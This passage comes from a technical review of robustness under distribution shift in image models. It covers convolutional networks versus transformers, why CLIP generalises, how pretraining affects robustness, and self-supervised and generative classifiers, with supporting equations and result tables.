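| + strided convolution | 80.2% | 52.1% | 65% |
| ViT-S | 77.9% | 54.2% | 70% |
| + DeiT recipe | 79.3% | 57.1% | 72% |
| + 12 blocks instead of 8 | 79.9% | 58.0% | 73% |

Squeeze-and-excite layers average each feature over the whole image, use the averages to compute one weight per feature, and rescale each feature by its weight. Strided convolution shrinks the map of positions by moving the kernel more than one position at a time, whereas the original network used averaging. The squeeze-and-excite layers added 6.2 points on ImageNet-C, more than the full DeiT recipe did, but only 0.8 points on ImageNet. So an architectural change can make a convolutional network much more robust without self-attention between positions. The best transformer still scored 5.9 points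 higher than the best ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, with almost the same accuracy on ImageNet.

Zhou and colleagues explain this lead by the way self-attention groups patches. The weight that patch i gives to patch j is

w_ij = exp(q_i·k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i·k_m / √d)

Here q_i and k_j are vectors of length d that the network computes from the two patches, and the sum runs over all patches m. The weights for each patch add up to 1, and the patch receives the weighted average of all patches' features. If the patches of a dog give most of their weight to one another, their features become more alike and independent noise partly cancels out. For example, averaging four patches equally halves the standard deviation of independent noise. Under simplifying assumptions, Zhou and colleagues show that self-attention has the same form as a step in a clustering method that compresses the input while keeping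 what is relevant.

They looked for this effect by feeding random noise into trained networks. In ViT-S, the noise shrank over successive blocks while the patches formed fewer, clearer groups. In ResNet-50, the noise shrank mainly where the network reduces the size of its feature maps, and levelled off in between. Grouping and noise reduction therefore occur together in the transformer, but the experiment did not change the grouping on its own, so it doesn't show that one causes the other.

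The arrangement of attention also affects robustness. Swin-T, a transformer that mostly restricts attention to small windows, scored 55.4% on ImageNet-C, below DeiT-S's 58.1%, although it was more accurate on ordinary photographs. Zhou and colleagues suggest that because attention weights must add up to 1 even when a window contains nothing useful, the network draws on irrelevant patches. Their design, FAN, applies attention to features as well as positions. Its small version has 28 million parameters, about as many as Swin-T, and scored 64.6% on ImageNet-C.

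Their comparison of DeiT-S with ConvNeXt-T, the modernised ResNet from Liu and colleagues, is less convincing. Zhou and colleagues call DeiT-S more robust because its retention rate is higher (72.7% against 72.0%), but ConvNeXt-T classifies more of the corrupted images correctly (59.1% against 58.1%). DeiT-S has the higher retention rate only because it is less accurate on clean images.

### Convolutional networks catch up

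Pinto and colleagues argued that a shared training recipe can also be unfair, because it may weaken one of the architectures. They compared released models that had been pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet, each with the recipe its developers had chosen. ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L each have about 195 million weights. ConvNeXt-L scored higher on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and Swin-L scored higher on ImageNet-A, in each case by at most 1.3 points.

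Pinto and colleagues found that neither architecture was clearly better, either overall or on calibration. Their study can help a developer choose between finished models, but it can't separate the effects of architecture and training. It does show that models can reach high accuracy on these test sets without self-attention.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, did separate them. (Two of them also co-wrote the DeiT-S comparison, but this is a different group from the one that built ImageNet-Sketch.) They trained every small network with the same 300-pass DeiT recipe and kept computation close to that of DeiT-S. They started from four variants of ResNet with depthwise convolutions, in which each kernel processes a single feature map, and made three changes inspired by transformers. The table follows the variant that ended up the most robust, with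 the patch and layer changes first on their own and then combined with larger kernels.

| Network | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.4% | 9.9% | 51.2 | 39.2% | 27.7% |
| Depthwise variant | 79.7% | 12.9% | 47.9 | 42.9% | 30.8% |
| With 16 × 16 patches only | 77.9% | 17.0% | 43.9 | 44.6% | 32.0% |
| With fewer layers only | 80.5% | 14.3% | 45.0 | 47.2% | 33.1% |
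| With all three changes | 79.2% | 20.2% | 40.9 | 48.7% | 35.2% |
| DeiT-S | 79.8% | 16.2% | 42.8 | 41.9% | 29.1% |

A ResNet begins with small, overlapping steps that preserve fine detail. Wang and colleagues replaced these with a single step that turns each 16 × 16-pixel patch into one vector, as a Vision Transformer does. This lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 1.8 points but improved all four robustness scores. Patches of 4 × 4 pixels gave no consistent gain.

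One likely reason is that fine texture no longer reaches the later layers, though a further experiment supports this only in part. Four small convolutions that shrink the image by the same factor of 16 raised accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet to 16.6%, almost as high as with the patches. But the error on ImageNet-C was 48.4, slightly worse than before. Reducing resolution early may therefore help with misleading textures, while the gain on corrupted images seems to need large, non-overlapping patches.

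Wang and colleagues widened the 3 × 3 kernels to as much as 13 × 13, to imitate the way self-attention draws on the whole image. Robustness generally improved, though the gains levelled off at the largest sizes. Depthwise convolution limits the extra computation, so going from 3 × 3 to 13 × 13 typically added only 0.3 billion operations to a network of about 4.6 billion.

**Fewer activation and normalisation layers.** A ResNet block normally has three activation layers and three normalisation layers, and Wang and colleagues kept one of each. They found the best positions by trial and offered no detailed account of why this improves robustness. The best place for the activation was after the layer that increases the number of features. ReLU discards negative values, so it may lose less information there, but the experiments don't test this. With the activation in the wrong place, the ImageNet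 accuracy of the variant in the table fell from 79.7% to 67.8%.

With all three changes, each of the four variants beat DeiT-S on all four robustness tests. However, the effects of the changes are not simply additive. In one variant that already had the other two changes, removing layers made every score slightly worse.

These results also suggest a different reading of the earlier distillation experiment. Bai and colleagues found that ResNet-50 failed to learn robustness from DeiT-S, and took this as a sign that the robustness came from the transformer's architecture. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with their new networks, which outperformed their DeiT-S teacher. But these networks had done about equally well without a teacher, so their robustness came from their own design.

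### What remains under a fixed recipe

Architecture can make a substantial difference. The final network in the table is only 0.8 points more accurate than the ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but 9.5 points more accurate on ImageNet-R and 7.5 points more accurate on ImageNet-Sketch. The line fitted to Taori and colleagues' baseline models predicts a gain of less than one point on shifted images. This prediction is rough, because the line describes an average over five test sets, but the difference is too large for general accuracy to explain. Some of it may come from selection, since Wang and colleagues chose among designs using results on the same test sets, while DeiT-S was not tuned this way.

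Attention is harder to credit with a general advantage. The depthwise variant and DeiT-S had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet before any of the three changes. DeiT-S did better on two synthetic test sets, ImageNet-C and Stylized-ImageNet, but slightly worse on two natural ones, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The same pattern held for a larger DeiT and ResNet-200. DeiT had done better on one natural test set, ImageNet-A, where ResNets are at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues did not test on ImageNet-A, but Zhou and colleagues report accuracies of 24.2% for ConvNeXt-T and 21.6% for Swin-T, which are almost the same size and were trained only on ImageNet.

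The experiments with a fixed recipe used 1.3 million training images and mostly networks with fewer than 100 million weights. Pinto and colleagues' comparison suggests that well-designed convolutional networks are also about as robust as transformers after pretraining on the larger version of ImageNet, although its training recipes varied. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that, with 300 million training images, transformers gained more robustness from added size than ResNets did, but their ResNets lacked the changes that later closed the gap with transformers. All six studies predate Mamba, so they don't show how state-space models for images would compare.

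For models of this size, the specific design affects robustness more than whether the model is a convolutional network or a transformer. Large patches, wide kernels and well-placed activation layers improved robustness without attention, and Zhou and colleagues' attention over features improved it further in transformers. These results don't support choosing a model just because it is a transformer.

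## Which distribution shifts does pretraining help with?

The first large gains in robustness to natural shifts such as ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet came with CLIP in 2021, although design changes can also make an image model more robust. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that ordinary ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, compared with about 6 for CLIP models. OpenAI's researchers had already found that architecture and model size did not affect the robustness of their CLIP models. But CLIP also differed from earlier models in its training images, use of captions and training objective, and any of these could have caused the gain.

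### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP consists of two networks that OpenAI trained together. An image encoder turns each picture into a vector, and a text encoder turns each caption into a vector of the same length. At every training step, the networks process a batch of B pictures with their captions. Let c_ij be the cosine similarity between picture i and caption j, which is 1 if their vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Dividing by a learned number τ, called the temperature, gives s_ij = c_ij / τ. The loss, as set out in *Interpreting CLIP*, is

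L = −½ Σ_i [ ln( e^(s_ii) / Σ_j e^(s_ij) ) + ln( e^(s_ii) / Σ_j e^(s_ji) ) ]

The first fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right caption for picture i, among all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability of the right picture for caption i. Suppose a batch has two pairs, τ is 0.1, and the similarity is 0.3 for matching pairs and 0.1 for mismatched ones. Each probability is then e³ / (e³ + e¹), or about 0.88. Training reduces the loss by moving matching pictures and captions closer together and mismatched ones further apart, which is why researchers call it a contrastive loss.

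The trained model can classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user puts each class name into a template, such as "an image of a lion", and encodes the resulting texts. The model then predicts the class whose text vector is most similar to the image's vector. The text vectors take the place of an output layer trained on ImageNet labels.

### Ruling out the causes one by one

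Fang and colleagues considered five possible causes: the number of training images, their source, the training captions, the text templates used in testing, and the contrastive loss. They ruled out the number of images by citing earlier results. In one of these, Taori and colleagues found that randomly removing training data lowers accuracy but doesn't change effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted data beyond what accuracy on the standard test set predicts.

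Fang and colleagues tested the effect of captions using images that had both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet pictures came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so they could recover the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of the pictures. They trained a ResNet-50 on these images either with CLIP's method and the captions or as an ordinary classifier with the labels. On most of the shifted test sets, both kinds of model followed roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP models. Starting the CLIP training from OpenAI's text encoder, which had learned from 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

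This comparison used a small dataset, and the caption-trained model reached only 31.5% on ImageNet. A second experiment used YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned web photographs on which CLIP training produces effective robustness. Fang and colleagues took a Vision Transformer that other researchers had pretrained on the pictures alone and fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 1.7 million pictures whose titles or descriptions named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, against 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on the same collection. A model can therefore gain nearly the same robustness from these pictures while using hardly any language.

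The remaining two causes also explained little. Fang and colleagues tried more than a hundred combinations of templates and class names. Some increased effective robustness, but only as much as replacing some of the model's answers with random ones would have. Several contrastive methods trained on ImageNet pictures without captions had little or no effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its training distribution, meaning the kinds of image in the training set and how common each is. They think captions help indirectly, by letting developers use varied web images without labelling them by hand. The experiments show that replacing ImageNet with web photographs affects robustness, but not which property of those photographs is responsible. Fang and colleagues credit the photographs' diversity, but the cause might instead be that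 they include more images like those in the shifted test sets.

### A second reference test

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, questioned whether there was a gain at all. Earlier studies had always used ImageNet's test set as the unshifted test. Models trained on ImageNet have an advantage on that test, so the line predicts higher accuracy for them on shifted images too. CLIP models lack this advantage, so their accuracy on shifted images looks better than expected.

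Shi and colleagues showed how much the choice of reference test set matters. They measured accuracy on ImageNet-V2 for models trained on ImageNet and models trained on YFCC-15M. The YFCC models appeared more robust when the reference was ImageNet, but the ImageNet models mostly appeared more robust when the reference was a test set taken from YFCC-15M.

Their solution was to use both references at once, which replaces the line with a plane:

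logit(shifted accuracy) = w₁ × logit(ImageNet accuracy) + w₂ × logit(web accuracy) + b

Here w₁, w₂ and b are fitted numbers, and web accuracy is accuracy on images held out from the web collection. Shi and colleagues fitted such planes to more than 100 models each, including some trained on mixtures of the two sources. Average effective robustness fell from 2.59 points to 0.77 for CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, and from 5.96 points to zero for models trained on 15 million images from LAION, another web collection.

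The plane also predicted accuracy much better than the line. On ImageNet-Sketch, the R² for the ImageNet and LAION models rose from 0.28 to 0.94. We should expect some improvement, because web accuracy helps reveal which collection a model learned from. But the plane also worked fairly well for models that Shi and colleagues did not use to fit it. Released CLIP models trained on LAION had an average effective robustness of 22.6 points with one reference and 1.3 points with two. On ImageNet-R, however, 7.5 points remained with two references.

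A developer who has to classify sketches still does better with CLIP than with a typical ImageNet model, but CLIP's accuracy on sketches is about what one would expect from its accuracy on web images. LAION contains many drawings, so a test set sampled from it probably contains some too. Accuracy on that test set may therefore already reflect how well a model handles drawings.

### How much comes from sketches in the training data?

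Two studies led by Prasanna Mayilvahanan measured the effect of such images directly, and their results at first seem to conflict. The first, *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023), found that 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images have near-duplicates in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified 35% of the sketches with no close counterpart in LAION and up to 69% of those with a near-duplicate.

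Researchers retrained CLIP without the close matches to test whether these caused its high accuracy. For each test sketch, they deleted every LAION picture that was more similar to it than the closest picture in ImageNet's training set. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, but the line for ImageNet models predicts only about 14% for a model with the retrained CLIP's ImageNet accuracy. Close matches therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's lead.

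However, the method removed sketches of dogs that resembled a test sketch of a dog, but left many sketches of other things. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues set out to remove the whole style (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, ambiguous or renditions (sketches, paintings and other images with simplified texture). They then trained classifiers on these labels and used them to select 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions from LAION. They also found that at least 6.4% of the images in the earlier study's most heavily pruned training set were renditions.

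They then trained the same CLIP model on different sets of 57 million images. The table gives average accuracy on test sets with images of the wrong style removed.

| Training images | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural images, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Leaving renditions out of the training data cuts accuracy on renditions by more than half and slightly raises accuracy on natural images. The accuracy ratio between the natural-only model and the random-sample model stayed about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so adding more natural images did not close the gap. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect this to hold for larger datasets, but they did not train on any.

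The two studies are therefore compatible. CLIP seems to need sketches in its training data, though not ones that closely resemble the test sketches. It can apparently combine what it learns about dogs from photographs with what it learns about sketches from drawings of other objects, though neither study tested this directly.

The natural-only model learned something useful for renditions. Networks trained on more photographs needed far fewer added renditions to reach a given accuracy on that kind of image. The score of 17.8% may slightly overstate what a model can learn from photographs alone. The researchers set the classifier so that about 98% of the images it accepted as natural were natural, so about a million of the 57 million may not be.

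Renditions do not explain all of CLIP's effective robustness, because the natural-only model had about as much on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet as CLIP models trained on all of LAION. Part of this robustness probably comes from the choice of reference test, an effect that Shi and colleagues described. With their second reference test, the average effective robustness of LAION models fell from 1.4 points to about zero on ImageNet-V2, and from 4.2 to 1.8 on ObjectNet.

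### What the starting weights can change

Most developers fine-tune a pretrained network such as CLIP on data for their own task, rather than using it only as a zero-shot classifier. Pretraining then supplies the starting weights. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) studied which failures better starting weights can prevent. They began with logistic regression, a linear classifier simple enough to analyse exactly.

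As in Miller and colleagues' linear example, each input x is a vector of d numbers with a label y of +1 or −1, and a classifier with weights w predicts the sign of w·x. Training minimises

L(w) = Σ ln(1 + e^(−y w·x))

where the sum runs over the training examples. Cohen-Wang and colleagues make two assumptions. The training inputs all lie in a subspace with fewer than d dimensions, which stands for the kinds of variation that are missing from the data, and the loss has a minimum. They prove that gradient descent from starting weights w_init, with a suitable learning rate, then converges to

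ŵ = w* + P(w_init)

The first part, w*, lies within the subspace and depends only on the training data. P(w_init) is the component of the starting weights perpendicular to the subspace. That component contributes nothing to w·x when x lies in the subspace, so the starting weights can affect predictions only for inputs outside it.

The gradient for each example is a multiple of its input x, so every update moves the weights within the subspace and never changes their perpendicular component.

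A small example shows both effects. Suppose the inputs are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the label agrees with the sign of the first number 90% of the time. The loss is lowest when the classifier gives the more common label a probability of 0.9. This requires 1 / (1 + e^(−w₁)) = 0.9, so w₁ = ln 9, or about 2.2. The second number is always 0 in training, so w₂ keeps its starting value.

A new input, (1, 2), has the correct label +1 and the score w₁ + 2w₂. If w₂ started at 0, the score is 2.2 and the prediction is correct. If it started at −1.5, the score is 2.2 − 3 = −0.8 and the prediction is wrong, even though both classifiers fit the training data equally well. Pretraining helps here if it supplies a suitable starting value of w₂, but it can do harm if the value is unsuitable.

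Suppose instead that the inputs stay the same but the label now agrees with the sign only 10% of the time. Accuracy falls from 90% to 10%, whatever the value of w₂. The training data determined w₁, and pretraining cannot change it.

Real fine-tuning differs from the theorem's setting because a deep network changes its features as it learns, and developers often stop before the loss reaches its minimum. The starting weights might therefore also affect predictions on familiar inputs. With these differences, the theorem suggests a hypothesis about deep networks but doesn't prove it.

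### Testing the hypothesis on deep networks

Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected pretraining to help with out-of-support shifts, which bring in new kinds of input, but not with in-support shifts, which only change how often familiar inputs occur. Suppose 90% of the cats in a training set are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. Reversing these proportions is an in-support shift, but it will mislead a model that relies on the setting.

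The first experiment compared 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet with 55 models pretrained on other data and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The largest pretrained model had a billion weights and had learned from two billion captioned images. Some of the pretrained models had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch, but none had more than 1.80 points of it on ImageNet-V2. CLIP's much smaller loss of accuracy on ImageNet-V2 does not contradict this, because those CLIP models were zero-shot and had not been trained on ImageNet.

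Released models differ in many ways, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues also altered ImageNet to create shifts of a known kind:

- **In-support:** a colour tint that predicts the class in training but not in testing, and a change in how common each class is.
- **Out-of-support:** a random tint that appears only in testing, and test images turned upside down.

The researchers compared a baseline Vision Transformer, trained from scratch, with two pretrained transformers of the same design, one of them from CLIP. They fine-tuned each pretrained model in three ways. The pretrained models had close to zero effective robustness on the in-support shifts and significant effective robustness on the out-of-support ones. Making the biases in the training data stronger or weaker did not change the in-support result. All the models had the same architecture, so it can't explain the difference.

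Natural shifts usually mix the two types. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell ImageNet pictures from those in a shifted test set, then used it to divide the test set into pictures that could have come from ImageNet and pictures that could not. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, pretrained models had much higher effective robustness on the pictures that could not have come from ImageNet than on those that could.

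On ImageNet-V2, pretraining helped very little on either part. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that even its less familiar images look much like ImageNet's, so models may fail on them because they are harder rather than because they are new. This explanation is plausible, since ImageNet-V2 closely repeats ImageNet's collection procedure. But it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a similar explanation could account for any out-of-support shift on which pretraining failed to help.

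Cohen-Wang and colleagues conclude from these results that, as a rule of thumb, pretraining can help a model extrapolate to new kinds of input but does not correct biases in the fine-tuning data.

### Repairing the fine-tuning data

If the rule is right, developers need a separate remedy for dataset bias, and its benefits should add to those of pretraining. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on satellite images, measuring accuracy on the region where each model did worst. The training images date from 2002 to 2012 and the test images from 2016 and 2017, and models usually do worse on regions with few training examples. The researchers used CLIP pretraining to help with the later years and retrained the output layer on balanced data to reduce bias between regions. Each method gave some effective robustness, and combining them gave the most. The two methods also mostly corrected errors on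 different images, as they should if they address different failures.

Another test used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the task was to decide whether a person was blond. About 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a model can do well by treating men as not blond. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on the worst of four groups: blond women, non-blond women, blond men and non-blond men. Fine-tuning CLIP on all of CelebA gave very little effective robustness over training from scratch.

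They then built a much smaller training set by editing photographs from CelebA to change the hair from blond to another colour or the reverse, keeping both versions of each. Each sex, age and hairstyle was therefore equally common in both classes, so these attributes could not help predict the label. Fine-tuning CLIP on 64 of these images gave high overall accuracy and greater robustness than fine-tuning on all of CelebA.

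All 64 images showed women, but the worst-group score also covered men. Pretrained models generalized from women to men better than models trained from scratch. Models trained from scratch on the edited images were also robust, but they needed many more examples to reach similar accuracy. As the rule predicts, the small dataset removed the bias, and pretraining made up for the dataset's lack of variety.

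Choosing equal numbers of pictures from the four groups was less effective than editing. With editing, developers also don't need to list every misleading attribute, because the two versions of a picture differ only in hair colour. But developers must be able to change the relevant feature and nothing else, which would be much harder for a tumour in a tissue image.

### Where the rule needs qualifying

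In the rule, "new" means new to the fine-tuning data. ImageNet contains few sketches, so ImageNet-Sketch is an out-of-support shift for a model fine-tuned on ImageNet. But if the model was pretrained on web images, those images may have included millions of sketches. The 2024 experiment by Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggests that this exposure accounts for much of the benefit of pretraining. Pretraining is most likely to help when its data contain inputs like those the model will later receive. Without such inputs, even a large dataset may help only a little.

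The claim about bias also has exceptions. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) studied web datasets in which some classes are far more common than others. A supervised classifier trained on such data tends to predict the common classes too often. CLIP's predictions depended much less on class frequency, even when its training captions contained little more than the class name.

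Wen and colleagues traced part of this to the contrastive loss. With a batch of 1,024 images from the captioned part of ImageNet, the model chooses among only about 600 classes at a time, so rare classes do not always compete with all the common ones. When they trained a supervised ResNet-50 to choose among random subsets of classes, it became about as robust to the imbalance as a CLIP model trained with simple captions. The training objective can thus reduce the effect of class imbalance in the pretraining data. This is compatible with the results of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who studied bias in the fine-tuning data and found almost no benefit from CLIP pretraining when class frequencies changed.

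A few counterexamples in the fine-tuning data may also help. In earlier work on language, Tu and colleagues argued that pretrained models sometimes overcome a spurious feature because they generalise better from the rare examples where it fails. Cohen-Wang and colleagues regard this as another form of extrapolation. This blurs the boundary, however, because blond men are present in CelebA but are so rare that they are almost a new kind of input.

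Many practical shifts combine new inputs with old biases. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes Camelyon17, the tumour dataset, as one where traces of how the training hospitals stained or collected their samples may have helped in training but mislead at the new hospital. Pretraining might help a model cope with the unfamiliar staining, but according to the rule it would not stop the model from relying on those traces. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists features that models exploit in other kinds of data, including rare words in text and clinical heuristics in medical data, and describes such reliance as quite common across machine learning benchmarks. This is consistent with the claim that pretraining leaves dataset bias in place, but testing the claim would require comparing pretrained networks with networks trained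 from scratch on the same biased data, as the CelebA experiment did.

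## Does the training objective change how a representation generalises?

Fang and colleagues attributed CLIP's robustness to its training images and found that its contrastive loss contributed little. But researchers can train a backbone with many other objectives, with or without class labels. Each objective requires the network to keep different information about its input, so two networks trained on the same images could generalise differently. This is hard to test because the strongest models usually also differ in data and size.

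### What each objective requires

An ordinary classifier learns by minimising −ln p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability it gives to the correct label y of an input x. It needs only features that separate the classes, so recognising water may be enough to identify sea turtles. The gradient of this loss with respect to the correct class's score is −(1 − p(y|x)), so a photograph whose correct label already gets a probability of 0.99 has almost no further effect on the weights.

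Self-supervised methods do not use labels. In view matching, the developer takes two crops of one picture, often changes their colours, and trains the network to give both crops similar vectors. The network must keep what the crops share and can discard what varies between them. Both crops of a turtle picture may contain water, so this objective doesn't stop the network from relying on a misleading background.

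Masked reconstruction hides some patches of an image and trains the network to predict them from the rest. A masked autoencoder (MAE) predicts the missing pixels, while other methods predict features that another network computes from the full image. The network therefore needs information about layout and texture, including details irrelevant to the class.

Two other objectives differ more from ordinary classification. A generative classifier learns how probable an entire image is for each class, so both the object and the background affect its loss. Researchers have also trained networks to reproduce people's judgements of which images are most alike. This objective changes the distances between representations and needs no class labels.

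### Self-supervision in DINOv3

Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, combined view matching with masked reconstruction to train a Vision Transformer with 6.7 billion weights. At each step, they cut two large and eight small crops from each picture. A student network learns to match the outputs of a teacher, whose weights are a moving average of the student's. Both networks turn an image's representation into probabilities over about 256,000 learned categories. If the teacher gives category k a probability t_k and the student gives it s_k, the view-matching loss is −Σ_k t_k ln s_k. The student must also predict the teacher's output for patches that it cannot see. The full loss is

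L = L_view + L_mask + 0.1 × L_spread

The last term spreads the vectors of different images apart. Without such safeguards, the network could match views perfectly by giving every image the same vector.

Siméoni and colleagues then used linear probing on ImageNet to compare the backbone with other large ones.

| Backbone | Trained with | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-C error (lower is better) |
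|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Images only | 87.3% | 81.1% | 65.4% | 81.7% | 66.4% | 24.1 |
| Web-DINO | Images only | 85.9% | 75.6% | 64.0% | 71.6% | 69.7% | 31.2 |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 88.4% | 91.1% | 71.3% | 86.9% | 79.0% | 19.6 |
| SigLIP 2 | Captions | 89.1% | 92.2% | 71.8% | 84.6% | 78.6% | 30.0 |
| Perception Encoder | Captions | 89.3% | 92.2% | 71.9% | 89.0% | 80.2% | 22.7 |
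| ViT-22B | Labels | 89.5% | 94.3% | – | 83.8% | 74.3% | – |

(ViT-22B's results come from a slightly different procedure, so they are not directly comparable.)

DINOv3 scores about 10 points higher than its predecessor, DINOv2, on ImageNet-R, 6 points higher on ImageNet-Sketch and 13 points higher on ObjectNet, but only 1.1 points higher on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Average accuracy on the five natural test sets, which include ImageNet-V2, rose from 74.8% to 81.9%. Based on the line for Taori and colleagues' baseline models, higher ordinary accuracy accounts for only about two points of that rise.

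DINOv3, which is trained without captions or labels, is also about as robust as the best caption-trained backbones, and has the lowest error on corrupted images. Its robustness extends to locating objects. On ordinary photographs, a detector built on the frozen DINOv3 backbone scored almost the same as one based on a version of Perception Encoder (65.6 against 65.3 on the standard measure, where higher is better). On a test set with six kinds of shift, the DINOv3 detector scored 66.4 against 64.0.

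However, the improvement over DINOv2 is weak evidence about the effect of the objective, because both models used the same basic losses. DINOv3 has about six times as many weights and was trained on roughly ten times as much data. Siméoni and colleagues selected 1,689 million pictures from about 17 billion on Instagram, then added public collections such as ImageNet and images similar to those in chosen datasets. They did add one new loss late in training, to keep the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the network. This mainly improved tasks such as outlining objects and had a mild effect on most tests of whole-image classification.

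Size alone doesn't explain the gain either. Web-DINO, an attempt to scale DINOv2 to 7 billion weights without DINOv2's careful selection of images, does worse than the smaller DINOv2 on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A. In a shorter experiment that changed only the data, Siméoni and colleagues raised accuracy on ObjectNet from 70.3% with unselected images to 72.8% with their full mixture. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by a similar amount, from 84.8% to 87.2%.

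### Modelling the input for each class

A generative classifier learns p(x|y), the probability of an input x given its class y, and then applies Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / Σ_c p(x|c) p(c)

Here p(y) is how common class y is, and the sum runs over all classes c. The denominator is the same for every class, so the classifier picks the class with the largest p(x|y) p(y). If turtle and tortoise are the only classes and are equally common, a picture that is three times as probable for a turtle as for a tortoise has a 0.75 probability of being a turtle.

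In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak built such classifiers from two kinds of generative model. For images, they used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. They add random noise ε to an image to make a noisy version x_t, and the network predicts the noise from x_t and a proposed class y. The probability itself is too hard to compute, so they use an approximation:

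ln p(x|y) ≈ −average of ‖predicted noise − ε‖²

The average runs over several noise samples and noise levels, and with equally common classes the one with the smallest error wins. For text, they used an autoregressive model, which predicts each token from the earlier ones. They put a token for the class at the front and added up the log-probabilities:

ln p(x|y) = Σ_i ln p(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1), y)

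They compared these models with discriminative classifiers, which predict the label directly. For each test, all the models were trained from scratch on the same data. Waterbirds contains images of birds whose background usually matches their type, CivilComments contains online comments that a model must label as toxic or not, and FMoW contains satellite images. "Shifted" means accuracy at a new hospital for Camelyon17 and accuracy on the worst group for the others.

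| Test | Standard, ordinary | Generative, ordinary | Standard, shifted | Best discriminative, shifted | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

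The generative classifier did best under shift on all five tests, though on CelebA it led the best discriminative method by only half a point. On Waterbirds and FMoW, it lay on the same trend line as the discriminative models, so its gain under shift came with higher ordinary accuracy. On CelebA and CivilComments, it lay above the line, meaning it did better under shift than the trend would predict from its ordinary accuracy.

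The image comparisons do not isolate the effect of the training objective, because the models also differed in architecture and size. The diffusion model had 395 million weights and the ResNet-50 had 26 million. Li and colleagues found that larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds, but even these were much smaller than the diffusion model.

The CivilComments experiment is stronger evidence because it used the same architecture and number of weights for both objectives. Changing from label prediction to p(x|y) raised worst-group accuracy from 35.7% to 61.4% but lowered overall accuracy from 91.4% to 79.8%. Training the model to predict the text as well as the label, without conditioning the text on its class, made almost no difference. The improvement therefore required using p(x|y) to choose the label, as well as learning to model text. But the matched label predictor was a weak baseline,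 since a different transformer, designed to read the whole comment at once, reached 53.3% worst-group accuracy with ordinary training.

### When generative classifiers lose

Li and colleagues used a simple artificial problem to find out when generative classifiers do worse than discriminative ones. Each label y is +1 or −1. A reliable feature has mean y and standard deviation σ, a misleading feature agrees with y in 90% of examples, and many other features are noise. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), the generative method, fits a Gaussian to each class. When σ was 0.15, LDA gave the misleading feature almost no weight after only 16 examples, whereas logistic regression needed thousands to do the same. When σ was 0.6, LDA did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and shifted data.

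A calculation with unlimited data shows why. Within a class the features are independent, so LDA weights each one by the difference between its class means, divided by its variance. The reliable feature's weight is 2/σ². If the misleading feature takes the values +1 and −1, its class means are +0.8 and −0.8 and its variance is 0.36, so its weight is 1.6/0.36 = 4.4. With σ = 0.15, the reliable feature's weight is 89, and it dominates. With σ = 0.6, its weight is only 5.6, and LDA classifies 63% of examples correctly when the misleading feature indicates the wrong class.

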